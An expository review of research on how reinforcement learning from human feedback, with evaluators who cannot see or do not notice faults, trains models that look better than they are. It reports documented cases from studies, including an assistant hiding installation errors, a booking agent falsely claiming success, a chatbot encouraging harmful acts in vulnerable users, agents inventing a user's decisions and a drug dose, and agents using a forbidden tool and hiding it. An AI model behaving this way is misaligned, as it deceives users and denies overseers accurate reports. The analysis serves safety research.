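However suspicious the evaluator is, training doesn't produce the right policy here. A suppressed attempt leaves either the same log as stopping or a log that shows a success, so it always looks better than stopping if CUDA has any chance of installing.

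In Lang and colleagues' other example, a silent log can hide a success instead of a failure. The assistant has to install Python and can then install NumPy, a package for numerical work. The default command logs only errors, so successfully installing NumPy leaves the same log as stopping after Python. A "verbose" option also logs success, but it fills the log with output the user would rather not see. Compared with having Python alone, a NumPy installation is worth 5 if it succeeds with the default command, −1 if it fails, and 5 − r if it succeeds with the verbose option, where r is the penalty for the extra output.

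Let t be the user's trust, the probability she gives to a quiet success when the log shows only Python. If NumPy installs half the time and r is 1, the values compared with stopping after Python are:

| Policy | True value | Apparent value if t = 0.9 | Apparent value if t = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Install NumPy with default logging | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Install NumPy with verbose logging | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

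The trusting user credits the assistant with an installation it never tried, so RLHF trains it to stop before trying. The assistant doesn't have to conceal anything. The user would have slightly underestimated a quiet success, and stopping also removes that error, so it meets both definitions. The suspicious user gives little credit for silence, so RLHF trains the assistant to produce the long log. She loses only half a point as a result, compared with 2 points for the trusting user.

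The switch comes at t = (p(6 − r) − 1) / 5, which is 0.3 here, where p is the chance that NumPy installs. Default logging is the best policy, but training doesn't select it on either side of the threshold, because it produces the quiet log only when the installation succeeds, whereas stopping produces that log every time.

Lang and colleagues checked these thresholds in simulations. They gave a reward learner the exact choice probabilities of an artificial user for 28 pairs of trajectories, then computed the best policy for the learned reward. They held the chance of a successful installation at 0.5 and varied the penalty and the user's belief. In the CUDA example, the policy switched exactly where the formula predicted. In the NumPy example, it differed from the prediction in four cases, where the assistant chose verbose logging when it should have stopped.

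The form of the reward model may explain those four cases. The learner gave every state a score and added the scores up. These scores can reproduce G_obs exactly in the CUDA example but not in the NumPy example. There, a failed NumPy install looks 1 point worse than doing nothing if Python wasn't installed first, but 1 + 5t points worse than stopping after Python if it was. A single score for failure cannot produce both gaps. The theorem instead assumes that the learner can give each trajectory any score.

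The simulations confirm the algebra. They are no evidence about how people read logs, because the artificial user followed the model by construction.

### Changing the assumptions

Real people don't make Boltzmann-rational choices. Lang and colleagues regard the assumption that they do as optimistic, and Filan and Emmons agreed in the interview that it is generous. If RLHF fails even under this assumption, it is unlikely to succeed with an evaluator whose choices are less regular.

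In one of their examples, even an evaluator who understood the problem perfectly and chose her answers strategically could not get the AI to prefer the best option. The AI can aim for outcome A, B or C, worth 1, 0 and 10. B and C look identical to the evaluator. Aiming for A or B always works, but aiming for C produces A one time in ten, so it is worth 9.1 on average. The evaluator's feedback can't distinguish B from C, so the learner gives them the same score. If that score is higher than A's, the AI aims for B, because that produces the favoured appearance every time. If it is lower, the AI aims for A.

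The theorem depends more on the assumption that observations are deterministic. Suppose the user spot-checks a long log, and the same trajectory looks worth 11 or −4 equally often, depending on which part she opens, for an average of 3.5. She compares it with a trajectory that always looks worth 1. With β at 0.2, she prefers the first trajectory 88 times in 100 when she opens the good part and 27 times in 100 when she opens the bad part, or about 57 times in 100 overall. From that overall rate, the learner infers a difference of 1.5, but the difference in G_obs is 2.5. Averaging her choices doesn't give the same result as averaging the values behind them, so RLHF no longer learns G_obs and the theorem no longer describes its result. The proof therefore doesn't cover random observations, but that is no reason to expect them to make RLHF safer.

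The evaluator in the model also doesn't know the policy that produced the log. If she knew the policy and how the environment worked, and reasoned as an ideal Bayesian, J_obs would equal J for every policy. Suppose attempts to install CUDA succeed half the time, and that after installing the drivers the assistant stops half the time and otherwise makes a suppressed attempt. Of every four runs, two then end in an early stop, one in success and one in a hidden failure. A user who knows this puts the chance that a driver-only log hides a failure at one in three, and expects a return of −1. She underestimates the return of each early stop by 2 and overestimates that of the hidden failure by 4, so the errors cancel.

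This works because a correct posterior, averaged over everything the policy might show her, matches the true probabilities of what the policy does. She wouldn't need to see a log, since she could calculate the policy's expected return directly. Lang and colleagues call these conditions unrealistic. The conditions also require her to judge the same log differently each time the policy changes, and a reward model that scores a trajectory independently of the policy that produced it cannot represent such judgments.

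A much weaker condition requires the user's suspicion to be correct only for the policy that training ends with. If the assistant always stopped after the drivers, she would be right to trust a driver-only log, but training on her feedback would lead it to hide failures. If it always suppressed errors, she would be right to treat every such log as a hidden failure, and training would lead it to log normally. Only normal logging is stable, and it never produces a driver-only log, so she can remain suspicious of that log without ever being wrong. Normal logging is the best outcome when CUDA installs half the time, but when CUDA installs one time in ten it is overjustification, even though nothing she sees contradicts her beliefs.

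In the interview, Emmons made a similar point using the example of a robot that washes dishes in a room without a camera. Even if the owner has a perfectly calibrated idea of what usually happens there, the robot still gains approval by carrying a clean porcelain plate out to show her, at the risk of dropping it.

He and his co-authors also considered letting the evaluator choose how suspicious to be, based on the policy her feedback would produce. In the CUDA example, this works when the installation is worth attempting, because any level of suspicion above the threshold leads to the right policy. It can't work when the assistant should stop instead, or in the NumPy example, where every belief leads to a wrong policy.

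Evaluators would also have to keep such a belief constant. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study in which priming people to think differently about an agent's abilities changed which behaviour they preferred. Evaluators usually judge an agent before its training is finished, so they have to guess at abilities it may never have.

Li and colleagues object that beliefs specified by hand, like h and t, do not carry over to open-ended tasks, where nobody can list everything a log might hide. This is a serious problem for predicting a threshold or correcting for the evaluator's beliefs, but it doesn't weaken the theorem, which holds for any belief, including an irrational one.

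### How far the result reaches

Many developers now use *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which skips the separate reward model and adjusts the policy directly to make preferred responses more likely than rejected ones. Lang and colleagues argue that this doesn't solve the problem. DPO is a special case of inverse preference learning, which converges on a policy that maximises the implicit reward that best fits the human's judgments. If those judgments came from partial observations, the implicit return is G_obs, because DPO relies on the same mistaken assumption about what the person saw.

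Filan suggested that the result might not depend on reinforcement learning, and Emmons thought he was probably right. The proof supports this, because it requires only two policies, one of which looks better than the other but is worse, and it doesn't depend on how someone came to prefer that one. A manager who tries several finished assistants and keeps the one with the most impressive logs faces the same two failures.

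Filan also asked whether the theorem would still hold with a different reference policy. The truly optimal policy might be an extraordinary teacher that explains everything it does, so an ordinary assistant could count as deceptive merely for explaining less. Emmons said the team had considered letting readers choose their own reference policy but feared that a poor choice would make the definitions misleading. He believed the theorem would fail for an arbitrary reference policy. It does fail if the reference policy is worse than the RLHF policy, but the proof covers any reference policy that is truly better than the RLHF policy and looks worse to the evaluator. One could therefore compare an assistant with a realistic alternative, such as the same assistant with error suppression disabled.

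Calling the first failure "deceptive" is more contentious, because the definition doesn't mention what the AI knows or intends. Filan pointed out that it also depends on how badly the human reasons. If a robot opened a refrigerator and its owner concluded that it had cleaned the whole house, opening the refrigerator could count as deceptive inflation. Emmons replied that the definition suits policies produced by training, because training favours opening refrigerators only if that earns approval. If it does, the robot will learn to do it by trial and error, without any model of the owner's mind. That is a good defence of the definition as a description of what training rewards, but it doesn't justify inferring an intention to deceive from an increase in overestimation.

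The word "overjustification" also covers more than showing off. In a variant of another of the paper's examples, an AI can aim for any of four outcomes. A and B look alike to the evaluator and are worth 10 and −100, while C and D look alike and are worth 6 and 4. Aiming for D sometimes produces B by accident, while aiming for A, B or C always succeeds. An evaluator who considers both members of a pair equally likely values the first pair at −45 and the second at 5. RLHF selects C because only aiming for C is certain to produce an outcome that looks like the second pair. Relative to A, this is overjustification, even though the AI has only avoided a good option that the evaluator might mistake for a terrible one.

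C is also worth more than it appears, so an evaluator who checks the AI's work and finds it better than expected cannot conclude that training went well. Finding it worse than expected does not prove that training failed either, since Lang and colleagues construct a case in which the evaluator overestimates the value of the best available action.

Filan wondered whether overjustification is a problem, since people worried about AI might welcome a system that makes an effort to keep them informed. Emmons described it as a trade-off rather than a new danger, and accepted that this caution can reduce reward. In the examples above, the loss is half a point for unwanted log output and 3.5 points for an installation that was bound to fail. The information may be worth that to someone who will use it to improve the next system, but the reward function in the model covers only the current task.

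Suppose each question has right and wrong answers, and an evaluator approves or rejects each answer with complete confidence. Average overestimation is then the share of answers that are wrong but approved, and average underestimation is the share that are right but rejected. If training raises the approval rate while the share of right answers stays the same, the evaluator must be approving more wrong answers, rejecting fewer right ones, or both. Anyone with an answer key can find out which by checking the evaluator's decisions against it.

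## Evidence from language models trained on evaluators with limited information

An answer key can show that an evaluator approves more wrong answers after the model is trained, but not why. She may have been unable to see the fault, which is the case Lang and colleagues' theorem covers. She may have had the evidence but too little time or skill to use it. Or the reward may have been wrong for reasons unrelated to what she saw. A different change should remove the effect in each case.

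| Cause | In the installer case | Change that should remove the effect |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator lacked the information | The assistant suppressed the error | Show her the full record |
| She had it but lacked time or skill | The error is on line 3,000 of the log | Give her more time, or find a better reader, with the same log |
| The reward was wrong for another reason | She sees the failure but rates only politeness | Change what earns a good rating |

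An experiment can identify the cause if it makes one of these changes and keeps the rest of the training the same. The best-known experiments did not do this, so they are better evidence that the effect occurs than of why it occurs.

### Approval without accuracy

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effect on real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained two small language models with about 7 billion parameters each. One read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The other wrote Python programs to solve assigned problems.

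The researchers then hired people to judge the model's outputs on 250 questions per task, without telling them which outputs came from before training and which from after. For the reading task, 35 native English speakers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

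Training barely changed how often the models were right, but it changed the evaluators' judgments considerably. The reading task appears twice below because Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one fitted to general chatbot preferences and one to judgments of answers like those in the task.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
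|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in question difficulty cannot explain the result. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

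The table also shows which kind of evaluator error changed, because the gap between approval and accuracy is wrong approvals minus wrong rejections, and the error rate is their sum. If accuracy stayed level, wrong approvals of programs rose by about 14 points and wrong rejections hardly changed, which is deceptive inflation relative to the model before training. In the reading task with the task-specific reward, wrong approvals rose by about 11 points and wrong rejections by about 5, so the evaluators also became more likely to reject a correct answer.

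These evaluators had the information they needed. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which most people would need around a quarter of an hour to read, and the evaluators had three minutes. They used the full three minutes both before and after training. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests. So the fault was present in what the evaluators were shown, but finding it took more effort than the time limit allowed, which Xing calls "hard because hidden".

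But these people did not supply the feedback that trained the models. For programs, the model was rewarded for passing the two easiest of the benchmark's tests, of which there were 34 on average. Wen and colleagues chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests per program. The trained model's wrong programs often passed every test that the later evaluators wrote. These programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so the evaluators had to rely on their tests.

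As a check, the researchers also trained models on true correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This rules out the explanation that training makes wrong answers more convincing whatever the reward. It doesn't show which defect in the original reward was responsible, because a perfect reward removes all of them at once.

### What the training grader could see

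In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on the reading experiment and found a problem in its code. The reward model was given the question, the two answers and the argument without the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it.

The model in training saw little more of each story, because the code cut it off after 482 tokens. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions, and in 86% to 89% of cases it judged that the shortened one did not contain enough information to answer the question. When they reran the original training, the model answered with the same letter on about 98% of questions. With two options, this gives about 50% accuracy regardless of the story's content.

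They then gave both the model and the reward model the full story, which required a newer model that could take in longer texts. They also had the model reason before answering instead of afterwards. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% over training, the opposite of the original result.

Wen and colleagues replied that the limits were intentional. They argued that real evaluators lack the time to check a long article, and that withholding the story from the reward model simulated this. Chandna and colleagues pointed out that the paper had not mentioned the restriction, and that in the earlier work it was modelled on, judges without the story had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations.

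The critics have the stronger argument against the paper's main claim, that the effect arises under a standard RLHF pipeline. Few developers would knowingly train a model to answer questions about stories that neither it nor its grader can read. But omitting the stories also makes the experiment match Lang and colleagues' theorem more closely than the paper suggested, because the training grader lacked the information altogether.

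The repair is not good evidence for the theorem because it changed more than the grader's view. It also gave the model the story during training, and a model that cannot read the story cannot learn to answer correctly, however good its grader is. The informative run would give the full story to the model but not to the grader. The outcome isn't obvious, because true answers might be easier to argue for, in which case even a grader without the story would raise accuracy somewhat. Chandna and colleagues did not report such a run, and each of their runs took eight high-end processors about three days.

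The researchers also ran the newer model with the old restrictions. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the learned reward rose, so they concluded that the reward hacking had already gone. That conclusion depends on defining reward hacking as a fall in accuracy. If the learned reward keeps rising while accuracy stays near chance, the gap between how good the answers look and how good they are is still growing. The run does show that the decline in the original experiment depended on the older model or on how the researchers prompted it.

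The programming result is more reliable, although the experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues said they would be somewhat surprised if these limits accounted for most of the effect. They didn't repeat the study with human evaluators for either task, so the finding that people approved more wrong outputs stands, but it comes from models trained in an odd way.

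### Users who could not see the failed booking

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models. In one setting, the user asks an assistant to make a booking, such as a flight, and the booking tool returns an error that the user does not see.

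An assistant that mentioned the error tended to get a bad rating. Within a few rounds of training, it was telling users that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it carried on as if it had never tried to book, or tried to talk the user out of the trip, for instance by bringing up the weather at the destination. This behavior closely resembles that of the installer that suppresses its errors. But lying improved the assistant's ratings only because the user couldn't see the failure and rated the assistant badly for reporting it. Williams and colleagues did not run a version in which the user saw the error, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each condition contributed.

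Another of their settings involved no hidden actions. Users told a chatbot acting as a therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and "gameable" users rewarded it for encouraging them. Their ratings were a bad guide to their interests, but showing them more of the chatbot's conduct would not have helped, because they could already read everything it wrote.

In this setting the researchers reduced the share of gameable users to 2%. The trained chatbot still encouraged harmful behaviour in those users and gave appropriate advice to the other 98%. It could recognise the gameable users from descriptions of their character. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests of flattery and toxicity, and a developer who sampled conversations at random would mostly have seen good advice.

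Williams and colleagues note that partial observability affects all users equally, while some users have a greater weakness for validation than others. This suggests a rough test for deployed systems. A model that misleads users because they can't see the relevant facts should mislead all of them, so if it misleads only a few, the cause probably lies in those users. The test is rough because some users check more than others. For example, a traveller who always looks up her reservation on the airline's website has more information than one who trusts the chatbot.

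The researchers tried the obvious fix, which was to use a second model to filter out harmful conversations before they entered the training data, but it worked badly. The assistant stopped lying about bookings but then learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to recognise as a fault.

These experiments all rely on simulated ratings, so they show what training on such feedback does, but not how many real people give it. Chandna and colleagues doubt that ordinary training on feedback from paid annotators has been shown to have the same effect, but they accept that optimising for user feedback has misled people in production systems.

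In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues took the idea of a hidden action further by training models on a series of tasks that began with flattery and ended with one in which the model could change a file the evaluator did not see. Williams and colleagues describe the resulting tampering as very rare, even though the tasks were carefully arranged to lead up to it. Wen and colleagues objected that Denison's team had designed the rewards to be exploitable, so the third cause was present from the start.

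### Agents whose steps nobody watches

By 2026, models worked for long stretches as agents, running commands and editing files, and users often read only the final report. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real coding sessions for what it calls overselling. An agent oversells if someone who read only its messages would think the work was more complete or better tested than it was, and the truth was available in the agent's own tool outputs or reasoning. It found severe cases in 1.8% of the sessions in a public collection, using one language model to flag cases and a second to argue against each severe flag.

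In one session, an agent had to interview the user and record her decisions for other agents to follow. The tool for asking questions was broken and returned sixteen empty replies. The agent wrote down a specific choice for each empty reply and saved the file as a record of her decisions. The user found out only because she wondered why nobody had asked her anything.

*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) contains similar cases from test tasks. An agent that was supposed to look up the dose of a blood thinner logged that it had found none, then reported a specific number. In both examples, someone reading the log could have caught the false report. Neither study changed how the agents were trained, so these examples don't establish why the agents came to produce such reports.

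*DecepEval* (2026) varied the incentives in the agent's instructions. Agents deceived more often under pressure than in neutral conditions in all three kinds of task. The paper warns that recipients who see only the final report may mistake partial progress for a finished job, but this comparison did not vary what recipients could see.

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt says he expects the main cause of the misalignment to be how developers grade hard-to-check tasks during training. This is plausible, but it isn't a test result, and he says he isn't sure how much of the problem would remain if the grading were perfect. A task can also be "hard to check" either because the grader lacks the evidence or because the grader lacks the patience to go through it.

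There is some evidence for a broader cause. *Why do models task game* reports that models which cheat more often on agentic tasks are also more likely to make up plausible answers to impossible questions, such as how to use a command-line tool that doesn't exist. In the second case, the only thing hidden from the user is that the answer is false. The researchers call this weak evidence of a general tendency to bluff, and say developers' priorities could produce the same correlation. Graders who failed to notice invented answers in training could also produce it.

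### Changing only what the judge is shown

The cleanest evidence on missing information comes from experiments on judges rather than on training. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had language models judge other models' outputs with and without the source material, and kept the rest of the prompt identical.

In one example, a system retrieved three passages about the cost of adding a second floor to a house and answered that they did not include the cost. A judge that saw only the answer found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the same judge could also see the passages, it pointed to the one that gave a price range.

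Kumar and colleagues used three judges, the most expensive of which cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. On a collection of fact-checking tasks where guessing would score 0.5, the judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The weakest judge with the source easily beat the strongest one without it, so within this range of judges, more skill could not make up for missing information. Hiding the right source among ten irrelevant documents did much less damage than withholding it. The share of errors the judges found fell by 2 to 5 points. People with three minutes and a long passage may well find such a search harder than a language model does.

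The researchers also had models revise their work on a judge's advice. Before revision, answers to one set of instructions met 84% of the requirements. After the models acted on reports from a judge that had seen the answers but not the instructions, this fell to 70%, and further rounds made it worse. Telling the models to revise without a judge's report raised the figure from 84% to 87%. A judge that saw the user's request and missed only the specific requirements did nearly as much harm as one that saw no instructions.

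So missing information alone can make a system worse when the system acts on the resulting feedback. The blind judge complained about things that were fine, and the models changed them in response. This mechanism differs from the one in the installer case. Unlike training, this loop did not select for answers that looked better than they were.

Li and colleagues trained agents to answer questions by searching. The agents also had a tool that would give them the correct answer, but they were forbidden to use it. The first of the three kinds of training scored only the final answer. In the other two, a monitor read the whole trajectory, and a separate model checked the monitor's accusations and turned the valid ones into penalties. The figures show how often the agents used the forbidden tool.

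| Agent | Before training | Trained on final answers only | With a fixed monitor | With a monitor that also trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.2% | 99.7% | 48.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.9% | 99.9% | 97.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 100.0% | 24.8% | 0.0% |

Training on final answers caused three agents that had almost never broken the rule to break it almost every time. In 5% to 15% of cases, they also falsely presented the result as coming from an ordinary web search.

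Li and colleagues attribute this to the evaluator's partial view, but the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct, so an evaluator who saw every step and scored by the same criterion would have given the same reward. The monitors added both a view of the steps and a penalty for breaking the ban on the tool. An experiment could isolate the effect of the view by giving two graders the same instructions, including the ban, and showing the steps to only one of them.

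The monitors in the last two columns differed only in whether they kept learning as the agent changed. Both read the full trajectory and worked under the same penalty scheme. The fixed monitor left between a quarter and nearly all of the rule-breaking in place, so here the second cause, a grader with the evidence but too little skill, was enough to sustain the behaviour.

The effect was much less consistent elsewhere. In a role-playing task where agents had to decide whether to admit a mistake or a hidden motive, the deception rate after training for task success rose from 88% to 93% for Gemma, fell slightly for the smaller Qwen model, and fell from 69% to 31% for the larger one. These results contradict Li and colleagues' statement that such training pushed deception to nearly 100% in all their settings.

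## When evaluators overlook what is in front of them

The readers in Wen and colleagues' experiment had the whole passage but only three minutes to search it. Li and colleagues' fixed monitor read complete records of the agents' steps but failed to stop much of the rule-breaking. In both cases the evidence was available but hard to find.

Economists described this problem long before anyone trained a reward model. *Measuring and Modeling Attention* (Caplin, 2016) quotes a 1960 paper by Block and Marschak about a man who sometimes chooses option a and sometimes option b. He may find the two almost equally desirable ("desirability"), or he may have trouble perceiving how they differ ("perceptibility"). Block and Marschak warned that records of choices alone could not separate these causes. Caplin gives the example of someone who picks an orange when an apple is also available. If they never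 noticed the apple, their choice is no evidence that they prefer oranges to apples.

### Attention as a limited budget

*Rational inattention*, a theory that grew out of work by the economist Christopher Sims in 2003, assumes that people cannot process everything in front of them but can choose what to examine. They will therefore make some mistakes, though they can choose which ones to risk. As Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021) explain in *Rational Inattention*, a person decides what to look into and how closely, then acts on what she finds. She weighs the value of a better decision against the effort of getting the information, which the standard version makes proportional to how much she expects to reduce her uncertainty.

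For a choice between two options, her best strategy then has a simple form:

log-odds of choosing option 1 = default + (value of option 1 − value of option 2) / cost of information

The default is the log-odds with which she chooses option 1 overall, before looking at the particular case.

Suppose a user approves or rejects the installer's runs with the full log, including any failure, on her screen. A correct verdict is worth 1 to her and a wrong one 0, and 80% of runs are fine. Dividing by the cost of information multiplies these values by 2.2. Her best strategy is to approve 87.5% of runs overall, so the default log-odds of approval are 1.95. For a good run, the log-odds are 1.95 + 2.2 = 4.15, and she approves it 98% of the time. For a failed run, they are 1.95 − 2.2 = −0.25, and she still approves it 44% of the time, because catching more failures would take more effort than it was worth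 to her.

If more than about 90% of runs were good, she would do best to stop reading and approve everything. So as an assistant improves, its reviewer has less reason to read, and her approvals become less informative about the remaining failures.

### Close options and hidden differences

Xing builds a model of RLHF comparisons on this theory:

observed log-odds = default tendency + attention multiplier × true difference in value

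The true difference is the difference the evaluator would find between the options if she noticed everything relevant. The attention multiplier acts as β does in the standard formula, but can vary between pairs of options. The default tendency covers anything that influences the choice regardless of the true difference, such as the order or format of the options.

In one example, the logs of a full installation and an openly failed one have returns that differ by 15. If the error is easy to see and the multiplier is 0.2, the user prefers the full installation 95 times in 100, as before. If the error is instead on line 3,000 and the multiplier drops to 0.01, the log-odds fall to 0.15, and she prefers the full installation only 54 times in 100.

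A learner that still assumes 0.2 infers a difference of 0.75 and scores the failure as only slightly worse than a success. It would get the same votes from two working installations whose returns really did differ by 0.75, though that comparison would be hard because the options are close rather than because the difference is hidden. If the user also has a mild default preference of 0.3 for shorter logs, and the failed run has the shorter log, the log-odds become −0.15 and most of her votes favour the failure.

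Xing calls the model a *reduced form*, meaning that rational inattention motivates the formula but does not fully imply it. The theory produces this form exactly when the evidence is in one state, as in the example of approving runs. An average over many states, such as errors of different sizes in different places, may not have this form.

The theory also concerns the evaluator's own payoff, which Xing assumes matches what the developer wants her to judge. This is a strong assumption for paid annotators, because an annotator who loses nothing by missing a dangerous error has little reason to search for it, however much it would harm the user.

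### Can any single score fit the votes?

If the multiplier is the same for every pair and there are no defaults, inattention shrinks all the differences by the same factor. This leaves the best policy unchanged, but identifying it takes more votes. If attention varies between pairs, inattention can change which policy comes out best.

If the log-odds are 1 for A over B and 2 for B over C, any scores that fit both must put A 3 above C, so the log-odds for A over C must be 3. The log-odds around the cycle from A to B to C and back to A then sum to zero (1 + 2 − 3 = 0). Xing proves that a single set of scores fits all the comparisons exactly if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle. If such scores exist, their differences cancel around any cycle. Conversely, if every cycle sums to zero, one can score some item 0 and score each other item by adding up the log-odds along a chain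 of comparisons, because every chain between the two items gives the same total.

Win probabilities can fail this test even when the majorities rank the options consistently. *The Network HHD* (2020), on cyclic competition in tournaments, contrasts two sets of win probabilities. In the first, A beats B 99% of the time, B beats C 99% of the time and C beats A 49% of the time. The majorities rank A above B and B above C, yet the log-odds sum to about 9.2. In the second, all three probabilities are 51%, so the majorities form a cycle, but the log-odds sum to only 0.12.

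Passing the test doesn't show that the scores are the true values either. If the appeal of a short log acts like a fixed bonus for each option, the bonus becomes part of that option's score and every cycle still sums to zero. A user who never sees suppressed errors judges each trajectory by G_obs, which is a single score, so her comparisons also pass perfectly.

Developers usually fit scores without running the test, and those scores can rank the options in the wrong order. In one of Xing's examples, options A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0, there are no defaults, and ε is a small positive number.

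| Comparison | True difference | Attention multiplier | Observed log-odds | Log-odds implied by the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | ε | ε | −2ε/3 |
| A over C | 2 | ε/2 | ε | 8ε/3 |
| B over C | 1 | 5ε | 5ε | 10ε/3 |

Every majority favours the better option. When each pair gets the same number of votes and the log-odds are small, fitting the Bradley–Terry model is nearly the same as minimising the squared errors in the log-odds. If C's score is set to 0 and A and B have scores a and b, the best fit satisfies 2a − b = 2ε and 2b − a = 4ε. This gives a = 8ε/3 and b = 10ε/3, so B ranks first.

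The observed log-odds around the cycle sum to ε + 5ε − ε = 5ε, but the fitted log-odds must sum to zero. The fit spreads this discrepancy evenly, so it misses each observed value by 5ε/3. This exceeds A's observed advantage over B, which is ε, so the fit ranks B above A. Xing finds the same ranking in the exact fit when ε is 0.4, where voters prefer B to C about 88 times in 100.

Attention could vary like this if B and C were two versions of the same program and A solved the problem by another method. A reviewer could compare B and C line by line and spot C's mistake at once, but comparing A with either would take more effort. B would then earn a high score because its advantage over C was easy to see.

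The ranking also depends on how many votes the developer collects for each pair. A would come first if the B–C pair received less than a third as many votes as each of the other two pairs. Collecting more votes in the original proportions would only confirm the wrong order.

The error in this example comes from the fitting, because counting majorities would rank the options correctly. Without defaults, the majority is right about any pair that receives some attention. But majorities give only an order, which is not enough for choosing between risky actions, and defaults can make the majority wrong.

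### What more votes can and cannot settle

Each pair of options gives one number, its log-odds, which depends on three unknowns: the difference between the options, the multiplier and the default. The 0.15 in the log example could come from a large hidden difference or a small visible one. It could also come from a difference of −15, a multiplier of 0.01 and a default of 0.3, in which case voters slightly favour the much worse option.

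Xing proves this for any set of comparisons. For any choice of values and attention multipliers, some set of defaults reproduces the votes exactly. If there are no defaults, the values have to agree with the majorities, but the votes still don't determine the sizes of the gaps between values. A larger reward model cannot resolve this, and a Bayesian prior would settle it only by assumption. The same problem arose with the woman who skipped her backups, since her choices revealed only the product of her belief and the value of her data.

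Low attention is costly even when the multiplier is known and there are no defaults. To decide which of two options is better with at most a 5% chance of error, a learner needs at least

3.24 / (attention multiplier² × gap²)

votes. The square arises because a small attended difference moves the share of votes away from one half in proportion to multiplier × gap, while the random error in that share shrinks only with the square root of the number of votes. Halving the attention therefore quadruples the votes required. For the error on line 3,000, multiplier × gap is 0.15 and the minimum is 144 votes. At a tenth of that attention it is 14,400, and at zero attention no number is enough.

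Overlooked differences also undermine the common practice of collecting labels on evenly split pairs. Under the standard formula, a vote is most informative about a difference when the outcome is close to 50–50. But if the split is even because nobody notices the difference, each vote is random, and choosing pairs more cleverly helps only if it leads to pairs that people examine properly.

### Votes from Chatbot Arena

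Xing looked for cyclic patterns in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public platform where people compare answers from two language models. The data held 57,477 contests between 64 models. Xing dropped ties, which made up 31% of the contests, and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes. This left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs from 32 models.

The cyclic part, which no set of scores can reproduce, made up 4.2% of the weighted sum of squared log-odds. Some of this would appear by chance, so Xing simulated votes from the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model 2,000 times. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% across the simulations and exceeded 3.5% in 5% of them. The observed share has a p-value of 0.008.

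The excess is probably real but small. The best scores lose 0.0034 bits of information per comparison, or about 0.0013 after allowing for sampling noise. The result held when Xing required 50 or 200 votes per pair instead of 100. It weakened to p = 0.06 when ties counted as half a win for each side, and lost significance when sparsely compared pairs were also included. A voter who misses a hidden difference may well declare a tie, so dropping ties may remove many of the comparisons that the theory is about.

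Attention is also only one possible cause of cycles. The votes come from many people and many prompts, and *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that pooled preferences can be cyclic even if each person's are consistent. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that cycles can also arise when different attributes dominate different comparisons. For example, a voter might judge one pair of models on accuracy and another pair on style.

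Carelessness alone can make the data fail the test, even when voters share the same values and find every pair equally easy to examine. Suppose the true log-odds are 2 for A over B, 2 for B over C and 4 for A over C, and voters respond at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed. The observed log-odds become about 1.68, 1.68 and 2.65, so the sum around the cycle is 0.71 instead of zero.

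Xing acknowledges that the data do not establish the mechanism, but offers a breakdown by prompt type as suggestive evidence. For coding prompts, the cyclic share was 8.1%, against 4.5% expected from noise (p = 0.088). For creative writing, it was 4.1% against 2.9%. Mathematical prompts showed no excess. Xing interprets this as the order the theory predicts, with coding the hardest to evaluate. But mathematical answers can also be hard to check, so the pattern doesn't clearly favour attention over the other explanations.

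### Response times, gaze and reading

Votes alone cannot identify attention, so Xing turned to an eye-tracking experiment. In *The Attentional Drift Diffusion Model of Simple Perceptual Decision-Making*, Tavares, Perona and Rangel (2017) showed 25 people two tilted lines, asked which was closer to a target angle, and recorded where they looked. The experimenters set the angles, so the true gap was known in each of the 31,854 trials that Xing analysed.

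The same difference in how close the lines were to the target affected some people's choices six times as strongly as others'. A choice carried 0.33 bits of information about the signed difference (which line was closer, and by how much) but 0.0001 bits about its size alone. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the lines were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. An extra second spent looking at one line went with a rise of 0.91 in the log-odds of choosing it, about the same as when that line was one step (5 degrees) more accurate.

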